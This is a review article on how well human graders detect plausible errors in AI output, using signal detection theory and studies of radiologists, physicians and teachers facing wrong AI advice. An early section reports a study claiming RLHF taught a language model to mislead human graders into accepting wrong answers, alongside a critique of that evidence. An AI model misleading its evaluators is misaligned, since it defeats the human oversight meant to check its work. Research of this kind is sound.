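# Do expertise, review time and incentives help graders catch plausible AI errors?

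## Checking an answer as a detection task

Human grading of AI output means having people decide whether an AI system's answer, proof, report or code is correct. The grader may be a freelancer with three minutes per answer or a surgeon reading a draft discharge letter. Graders pass a fair amount of wrong work, and organisations that depend on them tend to use some mix of three safeguards: choosing graders who know the subject, giving them more time, and paying them for accuracy or for each error found. Much of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from older kinds of checking, such as reading X-rays, refereeing papers and inspecting factory parts.

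A lot of grading goes into benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks developers use to compare models. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks, human experts score the models' work. The evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which covers remote-work projects, had at most 20 minutes to compare an AI's deliverable with a human one. A grader who passes wrong work inflates the model's score, so readers overestimate the model.

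Graders' verdicts also feed into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the first model until the second rates its outputs highly. If graders regularly accept a certain kind of error, the training can reward it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to show this happening in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The freelancers accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. In a second version of the experiment, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

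The rise deserves little weight. A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the rating model never saw the passage, and that the model in training saw a version cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. When the critics fixed this in one of the setups, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The first number in each pair is more reliable than the second, because the graders did have the whole passage and were already accepting more than four in ten wrong answers before the disputed training.

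In professional sign-off, a person takes responsibility for an AI's output before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act builds on this idea. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum's summary of Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system should interpret its outputs correctly, watch for their own tendency to overtrust them, and override them when necessary. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself improve outcomes; the human has to notice when something is wrong.

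### Solving, judging and taking advice

Studies of people working with AI often mix up three tasks. In solving, a person works on a problem without seeing an answer. In judging, which is what graders do, the person reads a finished answer and decides whether to pass it. In taking advice, the person reaches an answer first, then sees the AI's and may switch. A grader can solve the problem afresh and compare the answers, but doesn't have to, and many answers are too long for this.

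Figures from one task can be mistaken for figures from another. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people had reached their own answer and the AI then wrongly contradicted them, they kept their answer 80% of the time. This figure covers only cases where the person had already reached a different answer from the AI, so it isn't a detection rate for all the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, and the cases where it was wrong and the person initially disagreed made up only 13% of all cases. In most of the remaining error cases, people had made the same mistake themselves. On these averages, people therefore avoided roughly 0.13 × 0.80 / 0.23, or 45%, of the AI's wrong answers.

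People in advice studies also seem attached to views they have already formed. When they disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A grader who hasn't first worked out an answer has no such view to defend. Berger and colleagues also looked at new people who solved the disputed cases without seeing the AI's answer. Their answers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and against a wrong one only 47% of the time. People therefore sided against the same AI errors 80% or 47% of the time, depending on the task, and neither number is a grader's detection rate.

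### Four outcomes

A grader who must flag or pass each answer can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The error base rate, the share of answers that contain an error, is then 10%.

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is wrong (100) | Hit: 77 | Miss, or false acceptance: 23 |
| Answer is right (900) | False alarm: 204 | Correct pass: 696 |

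The hit rate H, also called the detection rate, is 77/100 = 0.77. The false-alarm rate F is 204/900 ≈ 0.23. These two numbers contain everything in the table apart from the base rate, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-pass rate is 1 − F. (Some papers count approval as the "positive" response. What Wen and colleagues call a false positive is a miss here.)

Neither rate means much alone. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives an example from memory research. If someone is shown 25 faces they have seen before and asked whether they have seen each one, they can score 100% by always answering "yes", even with no memory at all. The test only works if it also includes new faces. Similarly, if a grading study uses only wrong answers, researchers cannot tell a careful grader from one who flags everything.

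### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study perception, separates two things that H and F mix together. It assumes that each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as a step that does not follow, a figure that seems too large, or a vague unease. Wrong answers produce more of this evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so a wrong answer can seem fine and a right one suspicious. When plotted, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The grader flags any answer whose evidence exceeds some threshold.

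Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the grader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. A negative c means the grader flags answers on little evidence, and a positive c means the grader needs a lot of evidence to flag one.

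For the grader above, z(0.77) is about 0.74 and z(0.227) is about −0.75, so d′ ≈ 1.5 and c ≈ 0. This grader is moderately able and has no leaning either way. The second and third rows below keep that ability fixed and change only the threshold, solving the formulas for the two rates. The last row shows a grader with greater ability.

| Grader | d′ | c | Wrong answers caught, of 100 | Right answers flagged, of 900 | All decisions correct |
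| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.5 | 0 | 77 | 204 | 77% |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89 | 363 | 63% |
| More lenient | 1.5 | +0.5 | 60 | 96 | 86% |
| More sensitive | 2.5 | 0 | 89 | 95 | 89% |

The suspicious grader catches 12 more errors than the original but raises 159 more false alarms. Judged only by errors caught, this grader would rank level with the most sensitive one, despite being no better than the original at telling right from wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* while designing a test of how well people work with AI. Scoring only the errors a candidate catches rewards suspicion, so they also place true but surprising statements beside the errors and require candidates to leave those statements alone.

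Overall accuracy, in the last column, is also an unreliable guide. The lenient grader misses 40 errors but has higher overall accuracy than the original grader because most answers are right. A grader who passed all 1,000 answers without reading them would score 90%, higher than anyone in the table.

The share of flags that are justified also depends on the base rate. Of the original grader's 281 flags, 77 are justified, or 27%. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same H and F would produce about 8 justified flags and 224 false alarms, so 97% of the flags would be mistaken. In principle d′ does not depend on the base rate, but in practice people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

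The measure d′ separates ability from threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot confirm this assumption from flag-or-pass data, but they can check it by asking graders for graded confidence ratings. Another problem arises when a test contains only a few errors, because graders often catch all or none of them, and z of 1 or 0 is infinite. The most common correction changes only these extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of wrong answers for the hit rate and of right answers for the false-alarm rate. An alternative, which Stanislaw and Todorov say may be more satisfactory, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong answers and the number of right answers. With either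 correction, a d′ based on four or five errors is still very imprecise.

### Planted errors

All of this requires knowing which answers are wrong. The original grader passed 719 answers, 23 of them wrong, but the grader's own record doesn't distinguish those 23 from the other 696. In everyday grading, false alarms are therefore much easier to discover than misses, because someone may complain about a rejected answer or look at it again.

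A common substitute is to check whether graders agree with one another. *Remote Labor Index* reports 94.4% agreement between its evaluators. That is reassuring for the work they judged, because AI deliverables for those projects in October 2025 often had glaring errors, which two people will both notice. With subtler errors, two people can also agree because both missed the same thing. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program. Two students' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but the verdicts correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49. If the students' mistakes had been independent, their verdicts should have correlated with each other at only about 0.49 squared, or 0.24. The large excess suggests that students tended to misjudge the same programs.

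Researchers therefore plant known errors in the material and count how many graders find them. When Peh and colleagues instructed an AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused every time and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They also copy two kinds of error that earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries, which are including content the source does not support and leaving out relevant content.

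Detection rates depend heavily on which errors are planted. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested AI models as graders of medical answers with injected errors. The same four types of error, including missed contraindications and wrong treatments, were the easiest for all three models to tell from the original, while the hardest types varied more between models. People may not find the same types easy, but a detection rate for planted errors applies only to those errors, and a researcher who plants crude ones will make graders look better than they are. Planting also tends to make errors more common than they are in a grader's normal work. Researchers can avoid both problems by using answers whose correctness is established separately, such as a program that fails a thorough set of tests, but no such tests exist for most professional writing.

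### Plausible errors, automation bias and the three safeguards

A plausible error is a mistake in fluent, well-organised work that shows no surface sign of being wrong. Plausible errors move the two curves described above closer together. Some of the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues collected passed every test their graders wrote. The graders averaged 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program that failed only on large or unusual inputs could look just like a correct one.

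Automation bias is a grader's tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of it and describe two typical results: acting on a bad recommendation without verifying it, and failing to act because the system raised no alert. The bias can raise the grader's threshold for calling an answer wrong, so that they demand more proof of error from a machine than from a colleague. It can also act earlier, if the grader trusts the machine enough to skip the check that would have turned up the evidence. Romeo and Conti cite earlier reviews which found that people place more undue trust in outputs that are harder to verify. This is a problem for grading because plausible errors take work to verify.

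In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose sorting the influences on human oversight by whether they change sensitivity or the readiness to report an error. The three safeguards can be sorted in much the same way, with effort added as a third thing they can change.

Subject knowledge should mainly raise sensitivity. A pharmacist can recognize a dose that is ten times too high, which a layman would miss. But experts also differ in where they set the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that part of the disagreement turned out to come from different thresholds. Extra time raises sensitivity only if the grader uses it for more checking, such as recomputing a figure or opening a cited source, and the checking turns something up. Payment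 can also encourage more checking, but it can't supply missing knowledge. Paying for each error found also gives the grader a reason to flag more freely, which shifts the threshold and may leave sensitivity unchanged.

The freelancers in the study by Wen and colleagues had a little of each safeguard. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They still accepted over 40% of the wrong answers. The study did not vary their background, time or pay, so it cannot show which of the three was insufficient. Finding out would require experiments that change one safeguard at a time and count false alarms as well as hits.

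## Experts and novices shown the same wrong answers

Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so they usually recruit people with different amounts of experience, show them the same machine output with some errors in it, and compare how often each group accepts the errors. Most of these studies come from medicine. The machine suggests a diagnosis and the participant gives the final one. This mixes grading with taking advice, because participants who reject the machine's answer usually have to supply a better one.

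In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next, and saw the category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The system was simulated, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which served to establish its credibility, as Sánchez explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

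Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists were then more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct category, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

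RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five members, while the other groups had 11 each. Given the spread of scores within the groups, the true gap between the most and least experienced could plausibly be from about 13 to 38 points.

Sánchez also cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Ten right answers in a row probably encourage readers to trust the system, but the frequent errors afterwards probably lead attentive readers to trust it less.

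### What experts would have answered alone

An expert might reject a wrong suggestion because they would have answered differently unaided, because they know where mistakes tend to occur, or because they trust the machine less. The mammogram experiment can't separate these explanations. It has no readings without suggestions, so it doesn't show how well each group would have done alone on the 12 mammograms in question.

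Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, first collected unaided answers. They showed 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of children's eardrums, for 30 seconds each. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, each with a diagnosis from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on three.

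| Correct diagnoses | Students | Up to 5 years' work | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three images with wrong advice: alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| The same images with the AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Eighteen images with right advice: alone | 69% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| The same images with the AI | 83% | 81% | 83% | 87% |

The most experienced doctors did best on the three misleading images both before and after seeing the AI's wrong advice, but the advice lowered their accuracy by about as many points as everyone else's. Their lead over the students was 21 points before the advice and 19 points after. On this measure, experience helped them reach a better answer on their own but did little to help them stick to it. In relative terms they look more resistant, since they lost about a third of their accuracy and the students lost half. Three images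 are too few to tell which description is better.

The misleading images were also harder to begin with. Participants working alone got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the rest. If the 12 misleading mammograms were also harder than average, the AI didn't cause all of the drop in accuracy in that experiment.

People who started with the right answer often abandoned it after seeing wrong advice. In the eardrum study, this situation arose 322 times, and participants ended up with a wrong answer in 174 of those cases (54%). When the AI agreed with their right answer, they abandoned it only 9% of the time. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who were right and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The difference may be because participants in the eardrum study went through all 21 images before seeing any advice, so they may have forgotten their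 first answers. Answering independently probably helps most when people still remember their answer as they see the AI's. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports the general idea that answering first helps.

### Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis

An earlier experiment comes closer to grading. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and said whether they agreed. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, though half the participants believed it came from an AI, and six other radiologists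 helped check that the wrong advice was plausible. Participants got credit for disagreeing with a wrong diagnosis, whatever alternative they proposed, so the results measure how often they detected the errors.

Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected neither. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither. The rest of each group rejected one of the two, so the radiologists caught about 50% of the errors and the other physicians about 38%. The radiologists did about 12 points better but still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

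Gaube and colleagues conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but this is hard to establish from two wrong diagnoses per person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, about 25% would catch both and 25% would catch neither. If the other physicians all shared a somewhat lower chance, 14% would catch both and 39% neither. Both predictions are close to the actual results. The results are compatible with a few gullible physicians in each group, but nearly as compatible with everyone being moderately unreliable.

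The experiment also has some bearing on whether experts benefit from knowing where mistakes usually occur. Two of the eight cases involved the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, where readers of chest X-rays often miss things. A radiologist who habitually checks these places can catch an error there before forming a diagnosis. Yet accuracy on these two cases depended heavily on whether the advice was right, so many of the physicians either didn't know that things are often missed there or didn't check.

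### Years of experience and training on the task

In these studies, the experts with the largest advantage over novices had only a few years of training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 written breast-imaging cases. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. A language model wrote the cases, and two radiologists edited them and settled the correct answers. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was about right and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, and half of all the estimates were wrong. Because the same cases appeared with right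 and wrong estimates, differences in case difficulty can't explain the results.

The residents chose the patient's next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. When the estimate was wrong rather than right, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. The advanced group's lead therefore grew from 13 points to 44. The most worrying cases were the malignant ones with a falsely reassuring estimate, where the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

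Oddly, fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted the kind of error that misled radiologists with 15 years of experience. A likely reason is that the residents read a description of the findings, so they didn't have to spot them themselves. To someone who knows what the findings imply, a badly wrong risk estimate obviously contradicts the description. The cases also came in random order, with no opening run of right estimates to build up trust, and the residents answered an online form without being timed. The advanced residents clearly noticed the conflict. Asked to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, they gave right estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3.

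At the other extreme, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a task they had no prior knowledge of. The physicians used an invented drug to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision the physician saw whether the patient recovered, so evidence against the labels built up.

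In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for both groups. On average, the physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

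Part of the problem was that physicians who believed the label saw less evidence against it. In the second experiment, each physician treated an average of 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they typically saw only six or seven go untreated. They had few chances to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

Lay people had shown the same pattern in an earlier study by the same researchers. The two groters were not compared in a single experiment, so there is no exact figure for any advantage the physicians had, but nothing suggests that they had one. Medical degrees and an average of more than ten years of practice did not give them a general ability to notice when an AI was wrong. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI can be sensible when you know nothing about the disease. That reasoning justifies the early decisions better than the final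 ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing evidence from 60 patients.

Experience didn't help much in endoscopy either. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists, four of them classed as experts, looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. Each judged videos with and without a working AI system, which was wrong in 154 of 1,034 paired decisions (15%).

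The AI misled experts about as often as non-experts. When the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong, experts switched to the wrong answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). Experts were, if anything, less likely to accept a correction when they were wrong and the AI was right, doing so in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for non-experts. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that its answer "did not feel right".

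We can't conclude much about experts in general from these percentages, because the study had only four. The two groups also differed less than their names suggest. The experts reported having treated an average of 33 relevant cases over their careers, and the non-experts 19. Without the AI, the experts were right in 71% of the paired decisions and the non-experts in 68%, so the study was a weak test of whether the AI's effect depends on skill.

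Years of experience were also a poor guide to skill in the eardrum study, where doctors with up to five years of work were slightly less accurate on their own than the students (61% against 64%). The advanced residents had more specific experience, having recently done a rotation in the kind of case they were judging. An organisation choosing graders would probably learn more from a short test on the actual task than from a CV.

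### Better detection or more distrust

The cases with correct advice help show whether experienced people were detecting errors or just distrusting every suggestion. In the table below, a hit is a correct final answer after wrong advice, and a false alarm is a wrong final answer after correct advice. Each pair lists the least experienced group first and the most experienced second.

| Study | Share of advice wrong | Got past wrong advice | Went against right advice | Approximate d′ |
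| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30% | 20%, 46% | 20%, 18% | 0.0, 0.8 |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 25% | 38%, 50% | 25%, 10% | 0.4, 1.3 |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 14% | 17%, 36% | 17%, 13% | 0.0, 0.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, written cases | 50% | 45%, 89% | 23%, 9% | 0.6, 2.6 |
| Roser and colleagues, endoscopy | 15% | 37%, 33% | 19%, 19% | 0.6, 0.4 |

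These d′ values are rough. They come from group averages, and a participant who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong answer usually counts as a miss, which makes sensitivity look lower than it was. The false-alarm rates for chest X-rays also depend on reading the reported 40% and 38% gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice as percentage points.

Still, in four of the five studies the experienced group rejected more of the wrong advice and slightly less of the right advice. General distrust would have made them reject more of both. In the X-ray study, the radiologists needed slightly more evidence than the other physicians before rejecting a diagnosis (a criterion of about 0.65, against 0.5), but they caught more errors because they were better at telling wrong diagnoses from right ones.

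The results of a follow-up that used only correct advice are consistent with this. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists had about twice the odds of giving the correct diagnosis that other physicians had, meaning the less specialised physicians were more likely to reject correct advice. Marking the relevant spot on the X-ray raised these physicians' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Since none of the advice was wrong, the study can't show whether the marks helped them judge the diagnosis or just made them more willing to accept it.

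Experts' stated opinions of AI seem to affect their decisions less than one might expect. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had written it, but they followed it just as often. In the first experiment with the invented drug, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients.

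The evidence for lower trust comes mainly from military cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, views of AI and practice scores.

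Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures don't show that the cadets resisted bad advice without becoming more stubborn about good advice, because they must include many trials where the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of them. To reject right advice in 44% of all these trials, the cadets would have had to disagree with it almost nine times out of ten, which is very unlikely given that they got 77% of the practice trials right.

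The experiment therefore provides no usable false-alarm rate. Overall, cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, so a general reluctance to switch could explain much of their advantage.

The comparison has other problems. The public got 52% of the practice trials right on a question with two possible answers, so as a group they were close to guessing and had little judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's advice. They also took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may have made the cadets more discerning, but in their analysis neither background in AI nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model made physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all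 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### From pictures to arguments

Most of these participants were looking at a picture, which the AI's answer did not change. A radiologist who doubts the suggested category can look at the mammogram again. Someone grading an AI's proof or report is often reading the AI's description of the evidence and has to look elsewhere to check it.

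Expertise could matter more with written work, because a knowledgeable reader can test each step, or less, because a well-written argument leads readers through the AI's reasoning before they have done their own. The residents' cases are the closest match because they consisted of text, and they showed the largest expert advantage. But the AI contributed only a percentage and a short interpretation to those cases, and the findings that contradicted it were on the same page. A grader checking a long AI-written report may have no independent description to compare it with.

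The errors were also easier to catch in one respect. In all of the diagnostic studies, the machine's whole answer was wrong, so an expert who had worked out the right answer would notice the disagreement. A long report can reach the right conclusion and still contain a wrong dose or a misquoted figure, and an expert who agrees with the conclusion has to check the details to find the error.

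## Why specialists accept errors they are able to see

An expert may accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to recognise the mistake. They may also accept it even though they know enough, or have the evidence in front of them. Hiring graders with more knowledge solves only the first problem.

To tell whether specialists could have caught an error they accepted, researchers have to establish what they could have done without the AI's answer. The eardrum study collected unaided diagnoses first, and participants often abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. Another approach is to print the necessary information beside the wrong answer, so that everyone has it.

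### A wrong mark beside the evidence

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) took the second approach with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some exercises had four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others had one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The experiment randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

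The main measure was how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off, and one who worked from the list would match the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

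The AI label made the gap 22% larger when the mark was too harsh, after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, though the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

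The AI label moved marks by less than a third of a point. Even under the colleague label, teachers ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 3 points if they had ignored the list completely. Most of the problem therefore came from teachers' reluctance to overturn an existing mark, whether or not it came from AI.

It's hard to say how reluctant the teachers were, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some may have chosen not to follow the list's arithmetic. In their comments, several said that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life, and a teacher who thinks that way may not want to give anyone 2 out of 10. Others may not have done the sum. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, however accurate the marks, and the median teacher spent about seven minutes on all 21 questions.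 These doubts don't affect the comparison between labels, because the labels were assigned at random. But the experiment included no correct suggestions, so it can't show whether the teachers who corrected the mark were more discerning or just more willing to change marks.

Experience didn't help here either. The teachers averaged 20 years in the job, and Goulas and colleagues found no significant variation with years of teaching. The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those less confident in their technological skills. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups really differing,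 and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the intervals overlap. These results therefore don't establish that enthusiasts for technology make poor overseers. It is also odd that age appeared to matter when years of teaching did not.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation for the effect is weaker still. They suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent and responsible, which persuades teachers to leave the mark alone. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin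 when the mark was harsh. It's therefore hard to see how the AI label could have worked by making the grader look more able.

### Warnings and training

If people let errors stand because they trust the machine too much, telling them that it makes mistakes might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. The participants were students and people recruited online, but the task was simple enough for all of them to be competent at it. After practising with feedback, they classified images of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI then labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all of them with a 60–40 split in the same direction. Finally, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI.

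| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on misleading samples, AI on | Errors on the same type, AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 people) | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
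| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warned participants followed fewer wrong labels. In the first, they also did no worse than the others when the AI was right, which suggests the warning hadn't made them disagree with it indiscriminately. However, most of the samples the AI labelled correctly were very easy, so there was little room for a drop in accuracy to show up. The "20% wrong" wording seems to have worked better than the equivalent "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant.

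The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never had the AI. This time, the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still see some protection after it was turned off, because warned participants then did about as well as those who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did worse. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in that phase was not significant.

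The new group, who worked without the AI, matters more than the warning because it shows that nearly all of the extra errors were avoidable. People working alone misclassified 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while people with the AI misclassified about a third of them. About 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said afterwards that they had spotted errors in the AI's recommendations, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Even if everyone who noticed nothing had followed every wrong label, they would account for only about half of the errors. The rest must have come from people who knew, at least by the end, that the AI was making mistakes and had still followed some of them.

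A sentence on a screen is a weak intervention, and a long course might do more. The Pakistani trial that Sánchez mentions, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, 44 of these physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

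In *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps, under criteria set out when the trial was registered. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

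These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no planted errors. If the flawed recommendations affected only the cases they appeared in, accuracy on those cases fell by about twice the average difference, to roughly 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

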